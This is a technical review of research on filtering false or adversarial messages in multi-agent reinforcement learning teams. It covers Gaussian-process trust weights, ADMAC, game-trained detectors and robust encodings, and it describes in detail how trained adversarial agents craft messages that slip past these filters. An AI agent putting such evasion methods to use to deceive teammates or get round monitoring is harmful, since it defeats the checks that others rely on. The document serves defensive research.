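Here $\mathbf{z}_j$ is a random draw from the distribution in *j*'s message, $\mathbf{h}_0$ and $\mathbf{h}_1$ are learned linear maps, and $\sigma$ is a simple nonlinear function. There are $|\mathcal{N}_i|$ agents within range of *i*, including *i* itself, and the square root corrects for neighbourhood size. The result $\mathbf{f}_i$ goes to the network that chooses the action.

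If every weight is 1, this is an ordinary graph layer with one hop. A neighbour with a weight of 0 drops out of the sum. Agents don't pass on what they hear, so a false number can't reach a distant agent inside an honest neighbour's total. The report of 40 spread that way in the line of three agents.

In TarMAC, attention also weights each message, but a sender can raise its message's weight through the signature it chooses. With this filter, a liar can raise its message's weight only by sending one that fits better with the others.

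### An example with one number

Suppose each message is one exact number, and honest readings have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The receiver trusts its own reading of 1.0. It expects honest readings from a nearby neighbour to have a correlation of 0.9 with its own, and it starts with a 0.9 probability that the neighbour is truthful. For now, assume that a neighbour who isn't truthful always sends a plausible lie.

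If the neighbour is truthful, its reading follows a normal distribution with mean 0.9 × 1.0 = 0.9 and variance 1 − 0.9² = 0.19. If it is lying, the mean is 0 and the variance is 1. The receiver multiplies each density by its prior, 0.9 for truthful and 0.1 for lying, then divides the truthful product by the sum of the two products to get the probability that the neighbour is truthful.

| Neighbour's report | Density if truthful | Density if lying | Confidence |
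|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.915 | 0.266 | 0.97 |
| 0 | 0.109 | 0.399 | 0.71 |
| −1.0 | 0.00007 | 0.242 | 0.003 |

Suppose the neighbour's true reading is 0.9, but it misreports to make the receiver's sum as low as possible. Without a filter, a report of −1.0 adds −1.0 to the sum, and more extreme reports lower it without limit. With the filter, a report of −1.0 adds only −0.003. A neighbour that knows the formula can lower the sum most by reporting about −0.27, which gets a confidence of 0.37 and adds −0.10.

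An honest report would have added 0.87, so the receiver's sum is 0.97 lower than it should be. Most of that loss comes from the missing honest contribution, which the filter can't restore.

The third explanation, an implausible lie, matters when the receiver has nothing to compare a message with. If the neighbour is too far away for any correlation, the receiver expects the same distribution of messages from truth and from plausible lies. With only those two explanations, it would keep its initial confidence of 0.9 even in a report of 5.0. If it also allows a 0.01 probability of an implausible lie, spread evenly between −50 and 50, and lowers the probability of a plausible lie to 0.09, its confidence in that report falls to 0.013.

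### Recognising a picture from fragments

In their first experiment, Mitchell and colleagues had six agents decide whether a photograph showed an aeroplane or a car, as a simple stand-in for drones surveying terrain. The photographs came from the CIFAR-10 collection and measured 32 by 32 pixels. Each agent saw a 9-by-9 patch, about 8% of the photograph, and sent a message to all the others. The experimenters trained the team on 10,000 photographs without the filter and tested it on 2,000. They set the prior probabilities of the two kinds of lie so that honest agents received an average weight of 0.9.

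The experimenters then turned one agent into an adversary by giving it a network that changed its honest messages into ones that increased the other agents' errors. At first, they used a penalty to keep the false messages close to the honest ones, because the adversary might otherwise never have found messages that the filter didn't reject outright. They later removed the penalty.

They also tested two simpler filters. One rejected any message above a certain magnitude, and the other checked whether each message was plausible by itself. The table gives the honest agents' accuracy, and guessing would score 0.5.

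| Filter | No adversary | Faulty | Naive | Cautious | Omniscient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.750 | 0.742 | 0.502 | 0.549 | – |
| Magnitude limit | 0.720 | 0.714 | 0.723 | 0.563 | – |
| Each message judged alone | 0.745 | 0.727 | 0.733 | – | 0.540 |
| Gaussian process | 0.762 | 0.746 | 0.752 | 0.735 | 0.635 |

Without a filter, one naive adversary reduced the other five agents to guessing. All three filters stopped it because its messages were far outside the normal range. Checking the correlations between messages helped against the cautious adversary. This was the same agent as the omniscient adversary in the row above, trained to get past the filter that judges each message alone. The team scored 0.540 with that filter and 0.735 with the Gaussian process, which uses the correlations.

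The faulty agent did so little damage that accuracy hardly shows whether the filters detected it, but the weights they gave it do. The two simpler filters gave it an average weight of about 0.95, while the Gaussian process consistently gave it a low weight. With only 2,000 test pictures, differences of about one point elsewhere in the table may be due to chance.

Against the omniscient adversary, the team lost about half its advantage over guessing. The filter often failed to recognise this adversary's messages. The same messages increased the honest agents' loss, the error measure used in training, by 34% with the filter off and 29% with it on.

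The filter helped mainly by forcing the adversary to send milder messages. Without the filter, an adversary could increase the loss by 578%. (The paper's discussion gives 678%, but that is the new loss as a percentage of the old one.) The results don't include agents that judged only their own patch, so it's unclear whether a team under omniscient attack would have done better by ignoring all messages.

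The omniscient adversary had adapted to the Gaussian process, and its messages did slightly less damage against the filter that judges each message alone, with an extra loss of 0.106 compared with 0.148. A team might therefore benefit from keeping its choice of filter secret, although an attacker that had captured a robot could probably discover it.

### More liars than the filter expects

The designer has to set a maximum number of liars for the filter to consider. Mitchell and colleagues varied this maximum and the actual number of liars in teams of eight with cautious adversaries.

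| Liars present | At most 1 assumed | At most 2 assumed | At most 3 assumed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.768 | 0.746 | 0.751 |
| 2 | 0.578 | 0.748 | 0.737 |
| 3 | 0.522 | 0.536 | 0.707 |

When two agents lied but the filter was set to allow for only one, accuracy fell to 0.578. Under that setting, the probabilities that A is lying and that B is lying add up to at most 1. By the definition of the weights, their confidence weights then add up to at least 1, even when both are lying. The filter can reject one of them completely or give each half weight, but it can't reject both completely.

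Assuming too many liars lowered performance by only about two points when there was just one. A designer should therefore set the maximum number of liars high, unless that creates too many hypotheses to check. Eight agents have 17 hypotheses with at most one liar, 129 with at most two and 577 with at most three. Without a maximum, eight agents have 6,561 hypotheses and 20 agents have about 3.5 billion. Mitchell and colleagues consider the computation for the Gaussian process itself minor, because it includes only agents within radio range. In a dense group, however, there could still be too many hypotheses to check one by one.

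### Exploring a grid with a misleading member

The second experiment reused the coverage task in which Blumenkamp and Prorok had found that a self-interested agent learned to mislead its team. Six agents again explored a 24-by-24 grid. Each saw a 16-by-16 area around itself and could exchange messages with agents up to 16 cells away.

Mitchell and colleagues first trained a cooperative policy to collect examples of observations and positions. They used these examples to train the autoencoder and the Gaussian process, then trained a new policy from scratch with the encoder fixed. Each agent's own observation also reached its action network by a separate route, so the agent didn't lose detail about its own surroundings when messages were compressed.

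They measured coverage at step 58, by which time six perfect explorers could have covered everything, and at step 345, by which time one perfect explorer could have. All figures are percentages of the coverable area, averaged over 100 episodes.

| Team | Whole team, step 58 | Average cooperative agent, step 345 | Non-cooperative agent, step 345 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All cooperative, no filter | 71.9 | 16.4 | – |
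| All cooperative, filter | 70.4 | 16.4 | – |
| All cooperative, median | 50.9 | 16.4 | – |
| All cooperative, no messages | 45.9 | 16.3 | – |
| Naive adversary, no filter | 44.5 | 10.0 | 43.1 |
| Naive adversary, filter | 64.9 | 17.0 | 13.6 |
| Adversary trained against the median, median | 55.9 | 14.4 | 26.3 |
| Omniscient adversary, filter off | 52.6 | 12.5 | 34.7 |
| Omniscient adversary, filter on | 56.5 | 13.4 | 31.0 |

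With a naive adversary and no filter, the team covered the grid no faster than agents that moved at random with a preference for new cells, which reached 44.7% by step 58. The filter raised the team's early coverage to 64.9%. It also removed the adversary's advantage, and the adversary ended up with less than an average cooperative agent.

Mitchell and colleagues attribute the remaining gap between this team and a fully cooperative one entirely to the adversary's poor exploration. The early figures only partly support this. By step 58, the adversary had covered about 3 percentage points less than a cooperative agent would have in its place, but the other five agents together had also covered about 2 points less than usual.

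The omniscient adversary still covered more than twice as much as an average teammate. The filter raised the team's early coverage by only about 4 points, less than the typical variation between episodes. Even so, with the filter on and one adversary trained to get past it, the team reached 56.5%, well above the 45.9% of a cooperative team without messages.

### Comparing the filter with a median

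For the rows with a median, the experimenters replaced the sum in the aggregation formula with the median of each number across the neighbours. Like the trimmed averages used in agreement protocols, a median ignores extreme values whatever their source. It lowered an honest team's early coverage by about 20 points, because it filtered out most of the honest messages too. The honest team still covered nearly the whole grid by step 345.

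The comparison puts the median at a disadvantage because the team had learned to act on sums, and its policy had no chance to adjust when the experimenters swapped in the median. A team trained with the median from the start might lose less.

Under attack, the filter's advantage over the median depends on what the adversary knows. The median was tested against an adversary trained to defeat it, so the fair comparison is with the filter's result against the omniscient adversary, which had trained against the filter. Early coverage was about equal in these two cases, at 55.9% with the median and 56.5% with the filter. In an honest team, the filter did much better than the median.

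### What the receiver must know

The filter needs the true position of every neighbour relative to the receiver. If a liar can falsify its position too, it can claim to be somewhere its false message would fit, or so far away that the receiver expects no correlation. A team would need to measure positions independently, for example from the direction of radio signals. Mitchell and colleagues describe such methods as a possible complement to theirs.

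The filter also depends on agents having overlapping or otherwise related views. In the one-number example, a report of −1.0 gets a confidence of 0.003 when the expected correlation is 0.9. At a correlation of 0.5 the same report gets 0.79, and with no correlation it keeps the initial 0.9. If only one robot can see a room, it can therefore report a survivor without the filter rejecting it, even if it invented the survivor. The two experiments were fairly favourable in this respect. In the photographs, two randomly placed patches overlap about 40% of the time by a rough calculation, and in the coverage task the agents' views cover much of the grid.

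The calculation starts afresh at every step, so a receiver never builds up suspicion. In the example, a report of about −0.18 lowers the confidence from 0.9 to 0.5. If the receiver remembered this and the readings at successive steps were independent, a second such report would lower it to 0.1 and a third to 0.012. The filter instead gives 0.5 every time, so a liar can keep sending slightly suspicious messages without lowering the receiver's confidence any further.

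Mitchell and colleagues suggest using earlier messages, or checking whether a neighbour's actions match the observation it claims to have made. Piazza and Behzadan later used the second approach. Either check would leave an omniscient adversary with fewer lies it could use.

### Did the filter face designed attacks?

In *Mis-spoke or mis-lead*, Xue, Qiu and colleagues (2022) described the filter as a defence against random attacks. They thought it was unclear how well it protects against maliciously designed attacks, and objected that it works only in systems with attention.

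The 2020 results contradict most of this. Only the faulty adversary resembles a random attack. Mitchell and colleagues trained the others to do harm or to serve their own interests, and reported how the team performed against them. The omniscient adversary even knew more than the attacker that Xue and colleagues considered, which had no access to the team's networks. (They regarded full access as too idealistic.)

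The omniscient attacks may not have been as strong as possible, though. In the coverage task, the adversary trained against a filter that could compare its messages with those of all the other agents. During testing, the filter could use only messages from agents within range, so the adversary had prepared for a stricter check than it faced. The experimenters also penalised it for departing too far from honest messages. Both choices probably made the adversary more cautious than it needed to be, and a better-prepared one might have reduced coverage below 56.5%.

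The filter also has no certified limit on the damage that untested attacks could do. *Certifiably Robust Policy Learning Against Adversarial Multi-Agent Communication*, by Sun et al., provides one when the attacker changes fewer than half the messages a receiver gets.

The filter can't be added to just any system. Messages must be probability distributions from the autoencoder, positions must be known, and agents must not relay what they hear. The filter doesn't depend on attention, because its weights work in any graph layer that adds up messages.

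### Later uses of the idea

Piazza and Behzadan found that a simple autoencoder filter began to reject honest agents after the team retrained. They argued that the Gaussian-process filter would be just as rigid, but didn't test it. In the coverage version of that filter, the encoder stays fixed while the policy trains, so retraining the policy alone would not change how agents encode a given observation. Retraining could still change where agents go and what they see, and the filter would then need new training data.

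Rudzītis and Chiumento showed how much a receiver can gain by remembering earlier messages in *Trust-Based Information Filtering for Robust Decentralized Execution of Pre-Trained MARL Policies* (2025). Three simulated drones flew in a V formation, and each learned from normal flights what the others' reports usually looked like. The researchers then corrupted some reports by freezing them at old values, shifting them by a constant amount or adding random noise. They measured detection with the F1 score, which combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of bad messages caught and is 1 for a perfect detector. Comparing each drone's report with its previous one scored 0.997, compared with 0.623 for checking the drones' reports against one another.

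The comparisons between drones used plain differences rather than a model of how reports should vary with position, so the lower score doesn't measure how well the Gaussian-process filter works. The faults were also simple, and an attacker that invents a smooth false flight path would avoid the sudden jumps that reveal most of them. Rudzītis and Chiumento leave such attackers to future work. Good detection also didn't fully protect the formation. The best version of their filter, which replaced suspicious data with an average of the sender's recent reports, reduced the average formation error by only 6.8%.

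In *Robust Multi-agent Communication Based on Decentralization-Oriented Adversarial Training*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025) objected that filters of this kind add processing without changing the team's communication policy. They found that in one existing system, 30% of the channels carried nearly 70% of the communication. They trained an adversary to block the most important channels, then retrained the team to rely on them less. This limits the damage when a channel fails, but it doesn't by itself help a receiver recognise a false message.

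In *Fully Byzantine-Resilient Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, neighbours relay information from agents two hops away during training. Each agent uses the extra copies to identify reliable messages before it learns from them. This method addresses attacks on the links between agents, whereas the Gaussian-process filter was meant for senders whose original message is false.

A similar kind of weight has appeared in language models that consult several advisers. *BaRe-Mem* (2026) estimates the reliability $p_k$ of each adviser *k* and multiplies the attention its answer receives, before normalisation, by

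$$\left(\frac{p_k}{\max_{k'} p_{k'}}\right)^{\gamma},$$

where $\gamma$ sets the strength of the correction. The most reliable adviser always keeps its full weight, even if its reliability is poor. The confidence weights of Mitchell and colleagues don't depend on a ranking in this way, so several neighbours can have low weights at once, up to the assumed number of liars.

Song, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Towards High Semantic Fidelity*, mention the Gaussian-process filter as early work but compare their own system with two later defences, CroMAC and AME. They redesigned the messages as long vectors that still resemble the originals after noise has altered them and that a receiver can decode into statements about particular objects.

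Yu, Qiu and colleagues (2023) stayed closer to the original design in *Robust Communicative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Active Defense*. Their system, ADMAC, also gives each message a weight between 0 and 1 before adding up the messages' effects on the decision. But a network estimates the weight from the receiver's current observation and its memory of earlier ones, so a robot that has already searched a spot can give less weight to a report that the target is there. The network is trained on examples of attacks, which Mitchell and colleagues deliberately did not use.

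## Filters trained on examples of attack

Mitchell and colleagues trained their filter without any examples of attack. But a designer with a simulator can generate attacks and train a network on them. The network can learn to act sensibly on altered messages, repair them, or give them less weight. However, the next attacker may do something the training didn't include.

In *Adversarial Attacks On Multi-Agent Communication*, Tu, Wang and colleagues (2021) tried an early version of this with self-driving cars. Each car processes its laser scan with a neural network, sends the output of an intermediate layer to the others, and combines what it receives to detect nearby vehicles. The attacker changes each number in its message by at most 0.1, using the gradients of the victim's network to find the most harmful change. Random changes of the same size had no effect. In scenes with four cars, one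 attacker reduced the detection score from 89.93 to 52.31 out of 100.

Tu and colleagues then retrained the network on attacked messages, with a new attack for each training example. The table shows the detection scores for four cars.

| Attackers in training | No attackers in test | 1 attacker | 2 attackers | 3 attackers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 89.93 | 52.31 | 28.31 | 12.07 |
| 1 | 90.09 | 90.00 | 81.95 | 75.28 |
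| 2 | 89.71 | 89.68 | 88.91 | 88.33 |
| 3 | 89.55 | 89.51 | 88.94 | 88.51 |

A filter trained against one attacker removed almost all the damage from a single attacker, but three attackers still reduced the score to 75.28. A filter trained against three also worked against fewer, and it lowered the score by less than half a point when nobody attacked. As with the Gaussian-process filter, assuming too many attackers was safer than assuming too few.

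These attacks were small enough to leave most of the message intact. In the last cell of the table, all three teammates are attackers, yet the score is higher than the 82.19 that teams of two achieved with no attack, so the receiver apparently still got useful information from the altered messages. The training did not cover senders that replace the whole message, which leaves nothing to recover.

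Tu and colleagues point out that this kind of training requires the designer to know what the attacker can do. They also tried a method that doesn't require this knowledge, replacing the average inside the graph network with a median. With one attacker among four cars, this raised the score from 52.31 to 67.70, but without an attacker it lowered the score from 89.93 to 87.12.

In their tests, the damage also depended heavily on the attacker's access. With two cars, an attacker that had the victim's network reduced the score from 82.19 to 7.55. An attacker that trained its own copy, with the same design and data, reduced it only to 81.31, because two networks trained separately encode the same scene as different numbers. When the attacker also intercepted real messages and trained its copy to produce similar ones, the score fell to 72.45.

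### Detecting and repairing messages

The attacker that Xue and colleagues designed needs no access to the receivers' networks. It takes over one agent and adds a learned alteration to each message that the agent was about to send. A network computes the alteration from the agent's history, the messages it has received and its intended message. Reinforcement learning trains this network to lower the team's return. In simplified form, it maximises

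$$\mathbb{E}\left[-\sum_t \gamma^t r_t\right] - \alpha\,\mathbb{E}\left[\lVert m^{\text{out}} - m^{\text{adv}}\rVert^2\right],$$

where $r_t$ is the team's reward, $m^{\text{out}}$ the message the agent would have sent and $m^{\text{adv}}$ the one it sends. The second term keeps the altered message close to the normal one. The agent also keeps moving as it did before the takeover, so that its behaviour doesn't give it away. In practice the attacker had a lot of freedom, because $\alpha$ was only 0.001. In an example from one of the StarCraft tasks, the altered messages look quite different from the originals.

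The defence uses two networks to filter messages before they reach the receivers. A *detector* gives each message a probability of needing repair and flags it at random with that probability. A *reconstructor* replaces each flagged message with an estimate of the original.

The detector learns from the team's return and from labels that show which messages the attacker altered. The reconstructor learns to minimise the squared distance between its output and the original message. It also trains on unaltered messages, which it should return unchanged, so that a false alarm does little harm.

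The reconstructor can recover only what the attacker has left in the message. Suppose a message is one number and the attacker always adds 2. A true 0.3 arrives as 2.3, and the reconstructor can learn to subtract 2. But if the attacker sends 2.3 whatever the true number is, the reconstructor can do no better than return the average of all true messages. Yu and colleagues similarly object that a useful message contains something the receiver doesn't know, so the receiver can't work out what it was once an attacker has replaced it.

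Both networks also take one message at a time as input, without the receiver's own observation or the other messages. If an agent sends a normal message that describes the wrong place, the detector has little evidence that it is misleading.

### Three systems under attack

Xue and colleagues attacked three existing systems. CommNet controlled three predators on a 7-by-7 grid, where at least two had to grab a prey at the same time to catch it. TarMAC controlled cars at junctions. NDQ, a system that trains agents to communicate as little as possible, controlled units in the computer game StarCraft II. In one of the StarCraft II tasks, only a scout could see the enemy and had to tell the others where to go.

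In each case, one randomly chosen agent became malicious. This reduced CommNet's return by 40%, or by 33% in a version of the task that penalised failed catches. The filter restored the return to near its original level. NDQ's win rate also fell sharply, and the filter brought it back to about 60% in one task and 55% in the other.

| TarMAC's success rate | No attack | Attack | Attack and filter |
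|---|---|---|---|
| One junction, up to 5 cars | 99.9% | 87.2% | 96.4% |
| Four junctions, up to 20 cars | 94.9% | 88.8% | 93.2% |

The improvement on the larger map is uncertain, because both figures measured under attack have margins of error of 7 to 8 points. In the predator task, the experimenters stopped training the attacker once the team's return dropped to a preset level, so the filter may not have faced the strongest attack this method could produce.

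Neither network was enough alone. Performance stayed poor when the experimenters replaced the reconstructor's output with random messages, or when they picked the message to repair at random. But they didn't test a filter that drops flagged messages, so it is unclear how much repairing messages helps beyond detecting them.

### Why a fixed filter can be exploited

Next, Xue and colleagues froze the filter and let the attacker train again. The return in the two predator tasks fell by about 30% and 20%.

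A filter that no longer changes is a fixed target, like the frozen team in the coverage experiment, and the attacker can keep trying messages until it finds harmful ones that pass. Because the filter has learned to separate normal messages from those of one particular attacker, it may not classify other messages reliably, and the attacker needs to find only one kind that it gets wrong.

Retraining the filter on the new attack may not solve the problem, since the filter can lose its ability to stop the old one. The attacker could then switch back, and the cycle could repeat. Xue and colleagues therefore treat attack and defence as a *zero-sum game*, in which the defender's payoff is the team's expected return and the attacker's is its negative. They aim for the defence that gives the team the highest expected return against its worst attacker.

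To look for one, they use a method called *policy-space response oracles*, or PSRO, which keeps a collection of attackers and a collection of filters:

1. It plays every attacker against every filter and records the team's average return in a table.
2. It finds an equilibrium of the game in that table. This gives each side a set of probabilities for choosing among its policies, such that neither side can do better with other probabilities.
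3. It trains a new attacker against this random mixture of filters, and a new filter against the mixture of attackers.
4. It adds both to the collections and starts again, until the new policies are no better than the old ones or a set number of rounds is over.

Suppose filter 1 was trained on attack A, attack B was trained to get past filter 1, and filter 2 was trained on attack B. The invented figures below are the team's returns.

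| | Attack A | Attack B |
|---|---|---|
| Filter 1 | 38 | 26 |
| Filter 2 | 30 | 38 |

A team that always uses filter 1 is guaranteed an expected return of only 26, and a team that always uses filter 2 is guaranteed 30. If the team picks filter 1 with probability *q*, its expected return is 30 + 8*q* against attack A and 38 − 12*q* against attack B. Both equal 33.2 when *q* = 0.4. Choosing at random with this probability gives the team a better worst-case expected return than either filter alone, provided that the attacker can't find out which filter the team has picked.

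The return of 33.2 holds only for attacks A and B. A third attack might reduce the return against this mixture to 29, and PSRO would then add that attack to the table and train a third filter. But the loop can stop too early if reinforcement learning fails to find a strong attack that exists.

Xue and colleagues compared filters trained through this game with filters trained once against a single attacker.

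| System and task | Filter trained once | Filters trained through the game |
|---|---|---|
| CommNet, no penalty for failed catches | 40.74 | 41.75 |
| CommNet, with penalty | 31.91 | 35.38 |
| TarMAC, one junction | −4.24 | −4.08 |
| TarMAC, four junctions | −9.80 | −9.33 |
| NDQ, three banelings | 11.32 | 12.36 |
| NDQ, scout and two roaches | 16.33 | 17.70 |

The game-trained filters did better in all six tasks, by 2% to 11%. In two further StarCraft tasks, with two malicious agents in a team of four, the returns were 15.86 against 15.50 and 18.39 against 17.03. The first difference is hardly larger than the margin of error.

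These gains are hard to compare with the losses of 20% and 30% from the retrained attacker. The CommNet figures seem to use a different scale from the earlier tests, where a 40% drop left a return of 23, so the undisturbed team must have scored about 38. Xue and colleagues also don't report results for a fresh attacker trained against the finished mixture, which would directly test whether the game had fixed the weakness. The method takes a lot of computation, because each round requires two more training runs, and with 11 attackers and 11 filters there are 121 pairings to play.

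### One contribution per message

ADMAC, the system of Yu and colleagues, makes no attempt to repair a message. It limits how much a doubtful one can affect the decision. In most learned teams this is difficult, because the receiver's network mixes all its inputs in a complicated way and nobody can say how much one message contributed. ADMAC therefore uses a simpler decision rule. The agent computes a list of preferences, one number for each possible action:

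$$\mathbf{v}_i = f_B(h_i) + \sum_{j \neq i} w_{ij}\, f_M(o_i, m_j).$$

The term $f_B(h_i)$ contains the preferences that agent *i* derives from its own memory $h_i$, which includes its latest observation. $f_M(o_i, m_j)$ contains those it derives from the message $m_j$ and its current observation $o_i$ together. A separate network, the *reliability estimator*, produces the weight $w_{ij}$, which is between 0 and 1. A softmax turns the totals $v_i$ into probabilities, so action *k* has a probability proportional to $e^{v_i[k]}$.

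Under this rule, raising a message's weight always makes the action it favours most more likely. Call that action $k^*$, let $b_k$ be the message's preference for action *k*, and let $a_k$ be the preference from everything else. The probability of $k^*$ is then

$$\frac{1}{\sum_k e^{\,w(b_k - b_{k^*})}\,e^{\,a_k - a_{k^*}}}.$$

No $b_k$ is greater than $b_{k^*}$, so as *w* grows, no term in the sum increases and the probability cannot fall. In the same way, lowering the weight of a false message reliably reduces support for the action it promotes.

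### What counts as a reliable message

To train the estimator, Yu and colleagues needed examples of reliable and unreliable messages. They first trained the team without attacks. Then they ran the trained team, replaced some messages with random numbers, and altered others by following the gradient that made the agent's best action less likely. They collected about 300,000 examples.

A message is labelled reliable, whether or not it was altered, if the preference it assigns to the best action is above the average preference it assigns to all actions. The best action is the one the agent would most probably have taken if all the messages had arrived unaltered.

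Suppose a robot must go left or right and receives three messages. Message 3 would have favoured left, but an attacker has changed it to favour right.

| Source | Preference for left | Preference for right | Label | Estimated weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The robot's own information | 0.2 | 0 | – | – |
| Message 1, honest | 1.0 | 0 | Reliable | 0.9 |
| Message 2, honest | 0 | 0.5 | Unreliable | 0.4 |
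| Message 3, as intended | 0.8 | 0 | Reliable | – |
| Message 3, as altered | 0 | 3.0 | Unreliable | 0.1 |

Without the attack and with all weights at 1, the totals are 2.0 for left and 0.5 for right. The robot goes left with probability 0.82, so left is the best action. With the altered message and no filter, the totals are 1.2 and 3.5, and the probability of going left falls to 0.09.

With the estimated weights, the total for left is 0.2 + 0.9 × 1.0 = 1.1. The total for right is 0.4 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 3.0 = 0.5. The robot now goes left with probability 0.65. It would prefer left as long as the weight of message 3 stayed below 0.3. If the attacker found a message with a preference of 6.0 for right, that limit would drop to 0.15.

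Message 2 is honest but is labelled unreliable, because its advice differs from the decision the robot would make with all the honest information. The label does no harm here, but the method relies on the trained policy being good. If the policy tends to choose badly in some situation, the estimator will learn to give low weights to the messages that could have corrected it.

Unlike the Gaussian-process filter, the estimator never compares messages with one another, so it can't detect when three neighbours contradict a fourth. But it doesn't need the neighbours' views to overlap, and it doesn't need their locations.

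### How well ADMAC resisted attack

Yu and colleagues tested teams of five agents in three tasks where communication matters. In Food Collector, each agent looks for its own food and broadcasts the position of any food it finds that belongs to someone else. In Predator Prey, the agents search a 10-by-10 grid for a prey that doesn't move. In Treasure Hunt, each agent knows where its own treasure is but can't collect it, so it must guide the others there. Food Collector uses messages with a fixed format, and the other two tasks use learned messages.

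Attackers altered each message with a set probability and no limit on the size of the change. They added random noise, picked the most harmful of ten random messages, or followed the gradient for one step or five. The experimenters trained five versions of each system, ran 500 episodes per setting and counted the steps the team needed to finish.

ADMAC had the best results overall. TarMAC, which had no defence, suffered badly under the stronger attacks. A team trained on attacked messages, much as Tu and colleagues had done, coped better with strong attacks but was slightly slower than TarMAC when nobody attacked. AME, which acts on the consensus of its messages, partly resisted attacks but was slow even without them, because a consensus leaves out anything that only one agent knows.

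In a separate comparison, attackers altered 30% of the messages. Most of the benefit came from the reliability estimator, though the decision rule alone provided a little protection in some cases. Yu and colleagues also tested a team that received the correct labels instead of the estimator's guesses, which would be impossible in practice. That team did best, so better estimates would probably improve the results.

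They say that ADMAC has trouble where messages are likely to contain unique information, as in Treasure Hunt, where only one agent knows where each treasure is. When a message describes a place the receiver has never seen, the receiver has little besides the message's form to judge it by. The Gaussian-process filter had the same difficulty with the survivor whom only one robot could see. ADMAC also requires a fixed list of actions, so it can't yet control something like a steering angle.

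### Attacks that were not in the training

Yu and colleagues stress that none of the four test attacks appeared in ADMAC's training. But three of the four were designed to make the agent's best action less likely, as was the gradient attack used in training, and the two gradient attacks also generated their messages in a similar way. An appendix adds attacks that change the agent's action probabilities as much as possible, and ADMAC again performs well. The tests therefore show that the estimator can cope with attacks similar to those it learned from.

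The ADMAC experiments provide less evidence about attackers that plan further ahead. Every attack on ADMAC targeted the receiver's next action, whereas the attacker of Xue and colleagues learned to reduce the return over a whole episode. The messages attacked in the ADMAC experiments were also chosen at random, so no single agent lied consistently. Yu and colleagues do not say whether the gradient attacks took the reliability estimator into account. An attack that ignores the estimator may produce messages that would be harmful if given full weight but are easy for the estimator to detect.

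Mao and colleagues tested ADMAC against attackers that had trained against the finished team. ADMAC kept less than two thirds of its normal performance in every task where it could be trained. Xue and colleagues also saw a filter fail against a retrained attacker. Together, these results are good evidence that a filter can do well against the attacks it was trained on but badly against an attacker that has adapted to it.

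Another gap is where and when the attacker strikes. Xue and colleagues picked the malicious agent at random, and Yu and colleagues picked the messages at random. In *Finding the Weakest Link*, Standen, Kim and Szabo (2026) studied an attacker that chooses which agent to mislead, which of that agent's incoming messages to alter and when. The attacker knows the agents' networks and uses them to estimate where a change would have the most effect. They tested the attack in 30 scenarios, combining five tasks, two ways of communicating and three attack frequencies.

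Choosing the messages was about as effective as picking them at random, or more effective, in 29 of the 30 scenarios. In many of these it made little difference, and where it helped, the gain was usually modest. The full method, which also chose the victim, the moment and the action to provoke, made attacks more effective in half the scenarios.

The action an attack led to could matter far more than the message it used. On the larger traffic map, attacks that pushed a car towards any action other than its intended one did almost no damage. Attacks that pushed it towards the actions it rated worst raised collisions from about one in seven episodes to more than ten per episode. Some other attacks changed the victim's action at every attacked step and still hardly affected the team's reward. The number of altered decisions is therefore a poor measure of how well a defence works, because a filter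 that stops most attacks may still let through the few that cause collisions.

### Which ways of communicating held up

Standen and colleagues attacked teams that shared their full observations and teams that used RIAL, Foerster and colleagues' method, in which sending a message is one more action to learn by trial and error. Sharing observations made teams vulnerable in all five tasks. RIAL teams mostly withstood the attacks. They lost some reward, most clearly in a navigation task, but the attacks had no significant effect on how many prey they caught or on collisions at a single junction. On the larger traffic map, the most harmful attack raised RIAL teams' collisions from 0.16 to 0.67 per episode, compared with an increase from 0.14 to 22 for teams that shared observations.

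The simplicity of RIAL's messages may be part of the reason. There were only four possible messages, each a pair of numbers that were either 1 or −1. Its teams may also have relied less on messages. In the navigation task without any attack, they earned less than half as much as the teams that shared observations.

Because the set of messages is so small, the receiver could also replace whatever arrives with the nearest valid message, an easy defence that Standen and colleagues suggest but did not test. Neighbouring messages are 2 apart and the attacker could move a message by at most 1, so any change smaller than 1 would disappear. To have any effect, the attacker would have to swap one valid message for another, which a dishonest sender can do anyway because it chooses which valid message to send.

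The study shows that attacks placed at random can miss the most dangerous cases, so a training set built from them may contain few examples of those cases. It doesn't show directly that ADMAC or the filter of Xue and colleagues would fail against a selective attacker, because none of the teams tested had a filter. Some attacks improved the team's performance, which means that the agents had not learned to act well and makes the exact size of the effects less certain.

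Ma and colleagues retrain a team to rely less on its most important channels, which should leave a selective attacker with fewer good targets. A designer can also add the latest attack to the training set. Neither step guarantees protection against attacks that nobody has generated. Sun et al. try to provide that guarantee by voting over subsets of messages.

### Messages that survive corruption

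Another option is to make the messages harder to damage instead of filtering them. Song and colleagues do this with *hyperdimensional symbolic messages*. Every object, attribute and value gets its own long vector, and most of these vectors are random. To say that an enemy is at a certain position, the sender combines the vectors for "position" and its value by an operation called binding, then binds the result to the vector for that enemy. The sender adds the vectors for all such statements to form one message of up to 256 numbers.

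The receiver can reverse the binding to look up that enemy's position. This gives a noisy vector, which the receiver compares with the vectors of all possible values, taking the closest match as the answer. Each fact is spread over the whole message, so the right value is usually still the closest match when some of the numbers are damaged.

Song and colleagues tested this redundancy by using the same format to encode the messages of an existing system, MAIC, whose agents send each other lists of numbers that recommend actions. In a hallway task with four agents and heavy random noise, MAIC succeeded in 20.0% of runs with its ordinary messages. With encoded messages, it succeeded in 44.6% of runs using 256 numbers, 85.5% using 512 and 100% using 1,024. But the encoding lowered performance in harder tasks. In one StarCraft task without noise, MAIC's score fell from 78.8 to 70.6 even with 1,024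 numbers, because the receiver didn't always decode the recommendations correctly.

They also tested their full system, Herm, against attackers that used gradients. In the hallway task, Herm still succeeded in 92.7% of runs under the strongest one-step attack, while CroMAC, an earlier defence, dropped from 99.3% to zero. The results in StarCraft were much weaker. In one task, Herm's win rate fell from 67.2% to 18.6% under the same attack, not far above the 15.1% of a version of MAIC with AME's defence.

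All these tests damaged messages between an honest sender and the receiver. The encoding doesn't help if the sender correctly encodes a false statement, because the redundancy protects a false statement from noise as well as it protects a true one. The receiver can decode "There is a survivor in room 4" just as easily when there is no survivor.

The format could still make some lies easier to catch. A receiver can extract the claim about room 4, which is hard to do with an ordinary learned message, and compare it with its own observation or with what other agents say about the same room. Song and colleagues didn't test such a check, and it would again fail when only the liar can see the room.

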